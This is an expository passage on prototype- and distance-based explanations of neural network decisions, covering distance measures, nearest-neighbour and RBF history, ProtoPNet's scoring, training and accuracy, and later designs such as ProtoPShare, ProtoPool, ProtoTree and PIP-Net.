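# Prototype-based and distance-based explanations of neural network decisions

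## Explaining a decision by comparison with a reference

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a bird species, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The calculation uses millions of learned weights, and listing them would not explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a sparrow. Prototype-based and distance-based methods explain the decision by showing a reference that the network's internal numbers came close to. The reference may be a patch of a training photograph, the average of all the training sparrows, or a vector learned in training. People justify their own identifications in much the same way. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical images of tumours.

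An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at some layer for a given input. If the layer has 512 units, the activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, called the latent space, and one can measure its distance from other activations. The backbone is the part of the network that turns the input into the activations to be compared. Training tends to arrange the latent space so that inputs that call for the same output lie near each other. Comparing the raw photographs would be of little use, because a small shift in a sparrow's position changes many pixels.

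Someone chooses a set of reference vectors, or training produces them. For each new input, the network (or an analyst working on it afterwards) computes the distance from the input's activation to every reference vector and usually converts it into a similarity score, which rises as the distance shrinks. The references with the highest scores make up the explanation. Because a reference vector is only a row of numbers, designers usually illustrate it with patches of training images whose activations lie close to it, as Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) explain in *This looks like what?*, their survey of such models. A viewer can easily mistake the patch for the vector itself.

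### Kinds of reference

The simplest reference is a stored example, which is the activation of one training case. Anybody can look up the case, but it may be atypical or mislabeled. A class average is the mean of the activations of all training cases in a class. It smooths out the oddities of individual cases, but it may not be close to any real input. For example, if half the sparrows in the training set face left and half face right, and the two halves form separate clusters, their average falls in the empty space between the clusters.

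A learned prototype is a vector that is trained along with the network's weights to represent a recurring pattern in the data. A part-prototype represents part of an input, such as a bird's head. Training the vector does not by itself guarantee that it corresponds to anything a person could see, so designers have to add a step that ties it to real examples.

A direction differs from all of these because it has no location. An activation's score against a direction is the dot product of the two vectors, which keeps growing the further the activation extends that way. Oursland (2024), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance*, contrasts this intensity reading of a unit, where a large value indicates that a feature is strongly present, with a distance reading, where a small value indicates closeness to a prototype. Under a distance reading, an activation that moves past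 the prototype matches it less well.

A built-in explanation uses quantities from which the model produces its output. Chen and colleagues claim that their image classifier's explanations are "actually used during classification". A post hoc explanation comes from fitting something to a model after training. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, perturbs the input slightly many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Comparison with references can also be post hoc. For example, one can search the training set of an ordinary bird classifier for the photograph whose activation is nearest to that of a new photograph, and display it. The result looks exactly like a prototype explanation, but the classifier did not use this comparison to produce its output.

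An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones the model used. Post hoc explanations can sometimes be exact, because an analyst can sometimes rewrite a layer's arithmetic exactly in other terms. Elhadri and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that post hoc methods only approximate a model's predictions and never reach perfect faithfulness. But the two kinds of explanation do need different evidence. Anyone who offers a post hoc explanation must show that it matches the computation. A built-in explanation already matches the arithmetic by design, so its designer must show that the arithmetic means what the pictures suggest.

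### Three measures of nearness

Saying that an activation z is close to a reference vector r requires a measure of closeness, and three are in common use.

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between z and r, √(Σᵢ (zᵢ − rᵢ)²). It gives a one-unit difference the same weight on every axis. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (z · r) / (‖z‖ ‖r‖), where z · r is the sum of the products of their components and ‖z‖ is the length of z. It ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores length, so doubling every number in an activation leaves it unchanged.

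Mahalanobis distance measures how far z is from a reference r in units of the data's spread along each direction. It equals √((z − r)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − r)), where r is normally the mean of the data and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Oursland derives a more readable form using the data's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary. In this form, the distance is the square root of the sum of squared gaps between z and the mean along each component, with each gap measured in standard deviations. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's squared gap by its variance before adding.

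A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice matters. Let the references be A = (1, 1) and B = (3, 3), and let the activation be z = (6, 1). The data around both references have variance 25 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second.

| Measure | z compared with A | z compared with B | Closer reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | 5² + 0² = 25 | 3² + 2² = 13 | B |
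| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 25/25 + 0/0.25 = 1 | 9/25 + 4/0.25 = 16.36 | A |
| Cosine similarity | 7/√74 ≈ 0.81 | 21/√666 ≈ 0.81 | neither |

The gap of 5 between z and A is only one standard deviation, because the data vary widely along that axis. The gap of 2 between z and B, on the second axis, is four standard deviations. Cosine similarity cannot distinguish the references, because B is A multiplied by three and both point in the same direction. If A stood for sparrows and B for wrens, a classifier that picks the nearest reference would answer "wren" under Euclidean distance and "sparrow" under Mahalanobis distance, given the same activation and the same references. In both cases, the explanation would accurately describe how the classifier decided.

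None of the three measures is right in general. Cosine similarity suits cases where vector length reflects something irrelevant, but it discards useful information where length matters. Mahalanobis distance needs a covariance matrix, which has 131,328 separate entries in a 512-dimensional latent space, too many to estimate reliably from a class with a few dozen training photographs. A built-in explanation should report the measure the model computes. In a post hoc explanation, the analyst chooses the measure, and that choice can determine which example is the nearest neighbour.

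Some models also learn the distance measure. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe a family in which training adjusts both the prototypes and a matrix Λ in the distance (z − r)ᵀ Λ (z − r). Under Euclidean distance, the points equally far from a prototype form a sphere. A diagonal Λ stretches the sphere along the axes, and a full Λ can also tilt it. An outsider would need both Λ and the prototypes to check such a model.

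### Before deep prototype networks

Classifying by comparison is older than deep learning. Wilson (1972) traces nearest-neighbour rules to Fix and Hodges in the early 1950s. In *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, Cover and Hart (1967) state the rule as assigning to a new case the class of the nearest case already classified. A common variant lets the k nearest cases vote. The rule requires almost no training and no assumptions about how the data are distributed. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Cover (1982) reports that its probability of error is at most twice the Bayes minimum, the lowest error that any rule could achieve with full knowledge of the probabilities. If the best possible rule errs on 5 per cent of cases, the nearest-neighbour rule errs on at most 10 per cent. This bound holds for an infinitely large sample, which no real dataset provides. Few rules explain their outputs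 as well as this one, because the neighbour it identifies is the entire reason for the output.

Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, replaces the full store of cases with a fixed number of labelled prototypes. A new case takes the label of the nearest prototype. For each training sample close to the border between two classes, a popular version of the training procedure moves the nearest prototype of the right class slightly towards the sample and the nearest prototype of a wrong class slightly away from it. Nova and Estévez count it as an advantage that the resulting prototypes are typical of their classes, whereas support vector machines, a rival method, rely on extreme cases near the border. After many such moves, however, a prototype may no longer match any actual case.

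*Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* (Broomhead and Lowe, 1988) proposed radial basis function networks, in which each hidden unit has a centre yⱼ, often one of the training points, and responds according to the distance between the input and that centre. The output is a weighted sum of the responses, s(x) = Σⱼ λⱼ φ(‖x − yⱼ‖), where φ is a fixed function and λⱼ are the weights. With the centres fixed, finding the best weights is a linear algebra problem with a guaranteed solution, unlike training the ordinary networks of the time.

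Radial basis units mark out spheres in the input space, whereas ordinary hidden units cut it with flat planes, so one layer of radial basis units can handle a class that occupies several separate regions. The textbook case is the exclusive-or problem, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. The two points with answer 1 sit at opposite corners of a square, and no single straight line divides them from the other two. Lowe (2015), in *Radial Basis Function Networks*, recalls that the idea was slow to catch on before it passed 3,000 citations, and Oursland observes that modern deep learning makes little use of it. The weighted sum makes the output harder to explain, because every centre contributes something and the nearest one may account for only a small part of the total.

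*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) presents a model that groups data into clusters and represents each by a prototype, which is a real member of the cluster, and the few features that matter for that cluster. Given a collection of recipes, the model found a chili cluster, chose an entry named "Generic Chili Recipe" as its prototype, and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as the defining ingredients. It treats each new case as a mixture of prototypes. A separate classifier then predicts the label from the mixture weights, which adds a step between the comparison and the output. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which presents a later model for predicting health outcomes, objects that these weights are not directly interpretable because the prototypes themselves are not fixed. Chen and colleagues describe the Bayesian Case Model as a very close relative of ProtoPNet, their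 network for recognising images by part-prototypes.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

Comparison with references is one of several competing ways to examine a network's interior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides the field by aim: some researchers build systems that are interpretable by design, some ask why a model made a particular decision, and some ask how it solves a whole class of problems.

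A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether the activations carry certain information, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure each layer without influencing the network.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its purpose as replacing activations that mix many meanings with features that each have a single meaning.

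A circuit is a set of internal components and connections that researchers have shown to carry out a particular computation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe a circuit in language models that completes repeated text. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that followed it, "Sally".

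Sawant and Krejčí point out that a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. The same applies to a nearest neighbour found after the fact. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers replace or remove an activation while the network runs and check whether the output changes.

### What makes an explanation auditable

An explanation is auditable if an outsider can check that the model used the stated reason, that the reason is enough to produce the output, that people understand it correctly, and that changing the reason changes the output.

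The first question about an explanation by comparison is whether the network used the comparison to reach its decision. If it didn't, the explanation describes some other model. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan, and the bank shows the applicant an earlier borrower with a similar file who defaulted. If a clerk's search tool found that file after the refusal, the similarity played no part in the network's calculation, however alike the two files may be.

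Sufficiency is a separate requirement, because a genuine reason may be only part of what determined the decision. For example, a network might classify a photograph as "sparrow" while the explanation displays only its three strongest matches, two with patches of wrens and one with a patch of a sparrow. All three matches contributed to the sum, but forty weaker matches that weren't displayed changed the result to "sparrow". Someone who saw only the displayed matches would have predicted "wren".

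A reader can draw a false conclusion from a real match. A user who sees a match between two beaks may conclude that the network relies on the beak's shape when the backbone responds to its colour. In an early experiment, Kim and colleagues tested whether prototypes help people understand. Twenty-four participants each assigned 16 recipes to clusters. Prototypes from the Bayesian Case Model described the clusters for half of the recipes, and lists of top ingredients from a standard topic model described them for the rest. Participants were right 85.9 per cent of the time with prototypes and 71.3 per cent with the lists. Yet they reported no significant preference for either, so asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing what they can do with it. The experiment was small, and it measured whether people understood the clusters, which is easier than understanding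 why a deep network reached one decision.

The remaining check is whether the explanation lets the owner control the network's output. Suppose a classifier recognises horses partly by a photographer's watermark, and one of its prototypes is a patch showing that watermark. If the owner deletes the prototype and watermarked photographs of empty fields are still classified as "horse", the information reached the output by another route, and the explanation did not help the owner fix the fault. This can happen even when the network did use the deleted prototype, because another prototype may have carried the same information. A crude enough intervention will change almost any output by breaking the network, so the outsider should also check that the output changes in the way the stated reason predicts.

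## How a prototype network classifies an image

Much of the later work on built-in prototype explanations modifies or tests ProtoPNet, the part-prototype network of Chen and colleagues. In ProtoPNet, a backbone turns the image into a grid of activation vectors, a prototype layer scores how close the grid comes to each stored prototype, and a last layer adds up the scores for each class. Chen and colleagues developed it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing.

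### From photograph to class score

The backbone consists of the convolutional layers of an ordinary image classifier, which scan small filters across the picture. Chen and colleagues took these layers from standard networks such as VGG-16 that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and added two small layers. The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, each with up to 512 numbers. Each vector corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph, so the vector in the upper right of the grid mostly reflects the upper right of the picture.

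A prototype is a single vector of the same length, and it belongs to one class. With ten prototypes for each species, the bird model has 2,000 of them. For each prototype p, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance d² = ‖z − p‖² to each of the 49 vectors z, and converts it into a similarity score:

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and a squared distance of 10 scores 0.10, so a few near-perfect matches can outweigh many loose ones. The score rises fastest close to the prototype. Cutting d² from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.68, while cutting it from 0.30 to 0.29 adds less than 0.03.

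Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each grid position. The network uses only the highest to classify the image, so a sparrow's head counts the same wherever it appears in the picture. Enlarging the full grid of scores to the size of the photograph produces a heat map that shows where the match occurred.

Suppose a network has only two classes, the clay-colored sparrow and Brewer's sparrow, each with one head prototype. The input is a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. The grid vector closest to the first prototype is at d² = 0.02, which gives a score of log(1.02/0.0201) ≈ 3.93. The one closest to the second is at d² = 0.3, which gives log(1.3/0.3001) ≈ 1.47. These scores are realistic, since Chen and colleagues report 3.954 and 1.447 for head prototypes of the same two species. Some later papers print the formula with d instead of d², which would give 2.09 for the first match instead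 of 3.93.

The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

| Class | From its own prototype | From the other class's prototype | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow | 1 × 3.93 | −0.5 × 1.47 | 3.19 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 1 × 1.47 | −0.5 × 3.93 | −0.50 |

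The clay-colored sparrow wins. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, gives it about 98 per cent.

A full-sized model does the same with more terms. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a Lincoln sparrow matched a wing-and-body prototype of its own species with a score of 3.758 and a head prototype with 2.282. After training, the weights were no longer exactly 1, so the two matches contributed 3.938 and 3.101 points. All the contributions totaled 22.749 points for the Lincoln sparrow and 14.891 for Henslow's sparrow, the runner-up shown in the example. The last layer adds no constant (bias term) to the class scores, so the contributions account for the whole score of each class.

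### Training in three stages

The prototypes begin as random vectors, and the backbone begins with what it learned from ImageNet. In the first stage, training adjusts both together by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of making many small corrections that each reduce the error on a batch of examples. The last layer stays frozen at its starting weights. The quantity that training minimises has three terms. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of classification error, is large when the network gives the right species a low probability. The other two shape the latent space:

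- Cluster cost = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², where the minimum runs over all grid vectors z of training image i and all prototypes p of that image's own class.
- Separation cost = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², where the minimum runs over the prototypes of all the other classes.

If the sparrow photograph above were a training image, it would contribute 0.02 to the first sum and −0.3 to the second. Training can lower the total by bringing the clay-colored prototype closer to its match or by pushing the Brewer's prototype further away. Without the cluster cost, a species could have prototypes that resemble nothing in its photographs. The separation cost discourages prototypes for features that many species share, such as an ordinary brown wing, because photographs of other species would come close to them.

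The frozen weights serve the same purpose. If a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow is too close to a Brewer's sparrow prototype, the weight of −0.5 lowers the score of the correct class and the classification error rises. Because the last layer cannot change, training can only fix this by moving the activations or the prototype.

Both costs count only the closest pair in each image. One good prototype per species can therefore satisfy the cluster cost, and neither cost prevents two prototypes of the same species from becoming almost identical. Researchers have since tried designs with fewer prototypes.

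The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest grid vector from the training photographs of its own class. CUB-200-2011 has about 30 training photographs per species, so each prototype has about 1,470 candidates. The first stage uses a larger training set of about 1,200 images per species, made by rotating, skewing, distorting and flipping the originals. For projection, however, Chen, Li and colleagues' code package, *ProtoPNet*, searches only the original photographs, so that the patch shown to the user comes from an unaltered photograph.

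After projection, the prototype is identical to the activation at one position in one known photograph, so a patch of that photograph can represent it. An outsider can check this by running the photograph through the network and confirming that the distance between the prototype and that activation is zero. The check works only if nobody changes the backbone after the last projection, because any change would alter the photograph's activations but not the prototype.

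To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its grid of scores to the size of the source photograph, then crop the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains the top-scoring 5 per cent of pixels. Projection guarantees that the vector comes from a real image, but choosing the rectangle is a separate step, and other researchers have since disputed whether it shows the pixels that produced the match.

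The third stage of training keeps the backbone and prototypes fixed and adjusts the last layer's weights. It minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a class it does not belong to, which pushes those weights from −0.5 towards zero. The designers wanted the model to rely less on reasoning of the form "this is a clay-colored sparrow because it does not look like a Brewer's sparrow". In the two-class example, weights of 1 and 0 would leave class scores of 3.93 and 1.47. The probability of the right class would fall from 98 to 92 per cent, but the explanation would be simpler because each class score would depend only on that class's own prototypes. The optimisation problem in this stage is convex, so it has no false minima in which training could get stuck. The designers repeat the three stages until the results settle.

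In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues describe prototype networks as highly sensitive to settings chosen before training. They report that replacing Euclidean distance with a measure of angle makes the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to these settings.

### Whether projection changes the answer

Overwriting the prototypes changes the similarity scores and could make the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Theorem 2.1 of Chen and colleagues gives conditions that rule this out. Roughly, the image keeps its label if projection moves the prototypes only slightly and the correct class had scored far enough above the others.

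These conditions are much stricter than in the summary. For every prototype, the closest patch of the image must be the same before and after projection. Every class must have the same number of prototypes. The last layer must give each prototype a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, but the training described above keeps the weights for other classes fixed at −0.5 when it first projects the prototypes. A prototype of a wrong class may move by at most about a fifth of its distance from the closest patch of the image. A prototype of the right class may also move by only a fraction of that distance, and it must start within a distance of 1 from some patch of the image.

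The theorem therefore does not cover the photographs that supply the prototypes. When a prototype moves onto a patch of a photograph, it travels the entire distance to that patch, which is more than any fraction of it that the theorem allows, unless the distance was already zero.

The required lead is also large. Under the theorem's conditions, projection can lower the right class's score, or raise a wrong class's score, by up to m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), where m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the possible shift is at least 6.9 points. The theorem requires a lead of twice that, or about 13.9 points, which under softmax makes the right class about a million times as probable as the runner-up. The Lincoln sparrow in the earlier example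 led Henslow's sparrow by 7.9 points, in a model with twelve prototypes per class and retrained weights.

The theorem explains why small prototype movements are harmless for very confident predictions, but it is of little use for the close decisions that someone would want explained. Measuring a particular model's accuracy before and after projection is a more useful check.

### A predecessor that drew its prototypes

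Projection solved a problem in an earlier network from the same research group. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) combined a prototype layer with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the encoder compressed each image's 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the model learned 15 prototypes, each also 40 numbers long. Each prototype stood for a whole image, and the researchers used the decoder to turn its vector into a picture they could view.

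The training loss had four terms. The first penalised classification errors and the second penalised poor reconstructions. The third pulled each prototype towards its nearest encoded training image, and the fourth pulled each encoded training image towards its nearest prototype. When Li and colleagues left out the third term in a test on computer-generated pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. Some of the prototypes resembled each other when they left out the fourth, and parts of the data had no prototype nearby.

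Unlike ProtoPNet, the network passed the distances themselves to its last layer, without converting them to similarity scores, so a prototype supported a class through a large negative weight. For example, a prototype that looked like a zero had a weight of −25.66 for the class "0", so the farther an image was from it, the lower the image's score for that class. The correct class was usually the one whose score was reduced least, which is harder to follow than a sum of matches.

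The drawings could also be misleading. One prototype looked like a 2, but its most negative weights were −4.82 for the class "7" and −4.14 for "8", compared with −2.69 for "2". Li and colleagues interpret it as a prototype shared by the three digits, since a 2 with its tail hidden looks something like a 7. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, the designer assigns every prototype to one class from the start.

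The earlier model lost almost no accuracy on these simple tasks. It classified 99.22 per cent of test digits correctly, against 99.23 per cent for an ordinary convolutional network. In naming the viewing angle of the car pictures, it scored 93.5 per cent against 94.2, a difference of one of the 154 test images. On small greyscale pictures of clothing it reached 89.95 per cent, within the range of comparable ordinary networks. Its designers claimed only that it allows people to "partially trace the path of classification for a new observation".

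Chen and colleagues report that when they trained this architecture on natural photographs such as those in CUB-200-2011, its decoder failed to produce realistic images of the prototypes. Even a realistic image would come from another learned network, and a viewer could mistake that network's errors for properties of the prototype. ProtoPNet has no decoder and instead shows each prototype as part of a photograph. Its prototypes are also smaller than the whole grid, so it can compare a head and a wing separately.

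### Accuracy on birds and cars

To find out how much accuracy the design loses, Chen and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same backbones on the same bird photographs, cropped to the bird. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
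| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet did better with the older VGG backbones and worse with the other four. Adding up the class scores of several ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, but the explanation then contained several times as many prototypes.

The second dataset was Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car, 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images (*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, 2023). ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3 percentage points below that of the matched networks. With DenseNet-121 and 1,960 prototypes, for example, it scored 86.8 per cent, against 89.7 per cent for the matched network (*This Looks Like Those*, 2023). A combination of several ProtoPNets reached 91.4 per cent.

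In an early version of the work, Chen and colleagues also trained their network to classify tumours in mammograms as benign or malignant, using 1,520 training images and 328 test images. They report 82.6 per cent for their network and cite 84.0 per cent for VGG-16 from another research group's publication, so the comparison is looser than the one for birds.

Others have come close to the bird results. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports 79.58 per cent for a retrained model with ResNet-34 and 76.39 per cent with VGG-19, and *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations* reports an average of 79.75 per cent over five runs with DenseNet-161. For *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues ran the original code with its default settings for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They got 75.1 per cent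 on birds with VGG-19 and only 71.4 per cent on cars, which fits the complaint that the method is sensitive to its settings.

Cropping also affects the comparison. On uncropped bird photographs, *This Looks Better than That* (2024) reports that ProtoPNet is more accurate than the ordinary network with two of six backbones and less accurate with four. With VGG-19 it is 4.6 points less accurate, whereas it was 2.9 points more accurate in the original comparison on cropped photographs. According to the same paper, comparable studies set aside no separate validation images. Choosing the best version of a model by its test accuracy overstates how well it does on new images. For the improved network introduced in the paper, this added between 0.2 and 2.1 points to its measured accuracy, which is as large as several of the differences in the table.

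*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which combines image classifiers with genetic data, also reports mixed results. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. ProtoPNet scored 0.7 points higher than the ordinary network with ResNet-50 and 2.3 points higher with VGG-16, but 3.5 points lower with DenseNet-161. The backbones in all these tests date from the mid-2010s, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest. The evidence suggests that, on datasets of this size, replacing the usual last layer with prototypes typically changes accuracy by a few points in either direction, and more often lowers it with the stronger backbones.

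### The visible layers and the opaque backbone

Anyone who has the prototypes, the weights and a photograph's 49 activation vectors can use a spreadsheet to recompute every distance, similarity score and class score in ProtoPNet's last two layers. They can verify that a match contributed 3.938 points and work out exactly how the class scores would change if they deleted the matched prototype. An ordinary classifier's last layer is also a weighted sum, but its terms don't correspond to photographs.

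The backbone remains as opaque as it would be in an ordinary classifier. In VGG-16, about 15 million convolutional weights determine which image patches end up near each other in the latent space. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a prototype that displays a patch of a white pelican. A match with a new photograph could depend on the white neck, the orange colour of the beak or the beak's shape, and the heat map and score would be the same in each case.

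## Later designs and the number of prototypes they need

ProtoPNet gives every class ten prototypes of its own, so 200 bird species need 2,000, and the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet task would need 10,000. A computer can easily handle 10,000 prototypes, since at 512 numbers each they contain about 5 million numbers, a third as many as the convolutional weights in VGG-16. But a person who spent 30 seconds inspecting each prototype would need about 17 hours for the bird model and 83 hours for an ImageNet model.

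Many of these prototypes are redundant, which Elhadri and colleagues attribute to the fixed number per class. A yellow breast may distinguish one group of species from another, but every species in the group gets its own yellow-breast prototype. Later designers have reduced the duplication, but according to the survey, nobody knows how to find the best number of prototypes. A small set is easier for people to read, while a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful prototypes. A design can also reduce the total number of prototypes without reducing the number used in a single decision, or the reverse.

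### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPShare starts with a fully trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that respond to the same thing. Distance is a poor guide to which ones to merge, because ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes the prototypes of different species apart even when both respond to the same kind of eye. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, therefore compare the scores that two prototypes p and q produce on every training image x:

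similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (score(x, p) − score(x, q))²

Suppose prototype p scores 3.9, 0.2 and 1.1 on three photographs, and prototype q scores 3.7, 0.3 and 1.0. The squared differences add up to 0.06 and the similarity is about 17, however far apart the vectors are. Each round deletes one prototype from each of the most similar pairs, adds its weights to the other's, and briefly retrains the last layer. In one case, 18 prototypes from 17 species were merged into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings.

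With ResNet-34, merging reduced the 2,000 prototypes to 400 and gave 74.7 per cent accuracy on birds, compared with the 79.2 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for the full set. A ProtoPNet trained from the start with only two prototypes per species reached 72.6 per cent. Merging prototypes at random also worked surprisingly well until half were gone, which suggests that many of the originals contributed little. Merging requires extra training, because it starts with training the full ProtoPNet and then takes many rounds.

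Rymarczyk and colleagues also prove a theorem for merging that resembles ProtoPNet's theorem for projection. It applies only when the distance between the two merged prototypes is at most a fraction of the distance from the deleted prototype to its nearest training patch. Projection reduces the distance to the nearest patch to zero, so the theorem does not cover merging two different prototypes after projection.

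ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes from the start of training. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) gives the bird model a pool of 202 prototypes and each species up to ten slots. Each slot has a probability for every prototype in the pool. These probabilities start at about 0.005, and training sharpens them until one is close to 1. An extra penalty discourages assigning the same prototype to two slots of the same species. If all 2,000 slots are in use, the average prototype serves about ten species. The pool is about a tenth the size of ProtoPNet's set, but a class score can still depend on ten prototypes.

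ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting the average score over the whole grid from the highest score, so a prototype that matches plain sky everywhere gets a low score. In one example, a prototype for striped wings had a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, which gives 5.58.

With ResNet-34, ProtoPool classified 80.3 per cent of the bird photographs correctly, slightly more than a pruned ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes (79.5 per cent). TesNet, which keeps ten prototypes per class and trains them to point in nearly perpendicular directions, reached 82.7 per cent, also with ResNet-34. Rymarczyk and colleagues report this TesNet result themselves, yet they say that ProtoPool is the most accurate of the models they compare on birds, including those with many more prototypes.

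Sharing can also produce strange explanations, because a patch from one species becomes evidence for another. *This Looks Like Those* shows a ProtoPool explanation that matches the head of a brown thrasher to the blue head of a barn swallow.

### A tree of presence tests

*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, the ProtoTree. Each branching point has one prototype. If d is the distance from the prototype to the closest grid vector of the photograph, the photograph goes right with probability exp(−d) and otherwise goes left. The probability of going right is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities, and the prediction is the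 average of these probabilities over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf.

A tree nine levels deep starts with 511 prototypes and 512 leaves. After training, many leaves favour no species in particular. Deleting them, along with the tests that lead only to them, reduces the number of prototypes to about 202 and barely affects accuracy.

Every leaf contributes to the prediction, so a single path through the tree does not fully explain it. The designers tested two ways of using only one path. The first chooses the most probable leaf. It gave the same answer as the full tree for 99.9 per cent of test photographs, and its paths had 8.3 tests on average and at most nine, but finding that leaf still requires the probabilities from the rest of the tree. The second goes right at each test if the probability of doing so exceeds 0.5, so it needs only the tests on its own path.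 It agreed with the full tree on 98.7 per cent of photographs and was 82.07 per cent accurate, against 82.20 for the full tree. An owner who wants the displayed path to be sufficient can deploy this second version with little loss of accuracy.

The tree's path to a prediction may consist mostly of features the image lacks. Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a tree could identify a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings, but many other birds lack these too. A reader also cannot check an absence by looking at one highlighted patch. However, the tree can make a bad rule easy to spot. One ProtoTree separated the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the training photographs usually showed the tern against sky or water.

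ProtoTree scored 82.2 per cent on birds and ProtoPNet 79.2, but their different backbones could account for the entire gap. ProtoTree used ResNet-50 trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while the ProtoPNet figure comes from ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. ProtoPool's score rose from 80.3 to 85.5 per cent with ProtoTree's backbone. On cars, where both backbones were trained on ImageNet, ProtoTree led ProtoPNet by only half a point.

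### Prototypes without stored vectors

PIP-Net uses each channel of the backbone's output as a prototype, so it does not store prototype vectors or compute distances to them. The backbone computes one value per channel at every grid position, and a softmax at each position turns these values into shares that add up to 1. A channel's presence score is its highest share anywhere in the grid. A class score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by a non-negative weight.

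*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem with learning prototypes from class labels alone. Their example is a toy task in which cartoon children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only to predict the label could use a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. To prevent this, Nauta and colleagues first train the backbone without labels. They make two versions of each photograph, altered in ways a person would consider unimportant, and train the network to assign both versions of a patch to the same prototype.

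For two versions with shares z′ and z″, the loss is −log(z′ · z″). If both versions have a share of 0.9 for one prototype and 0.1 for another, the dot product is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The loss is zero only when both have a share of 1 for the same prototype. A second term penalises prototypes that are absent from a whole batch of images, since the network could otherwise minimise the first term by assigning every patch to one prototype.

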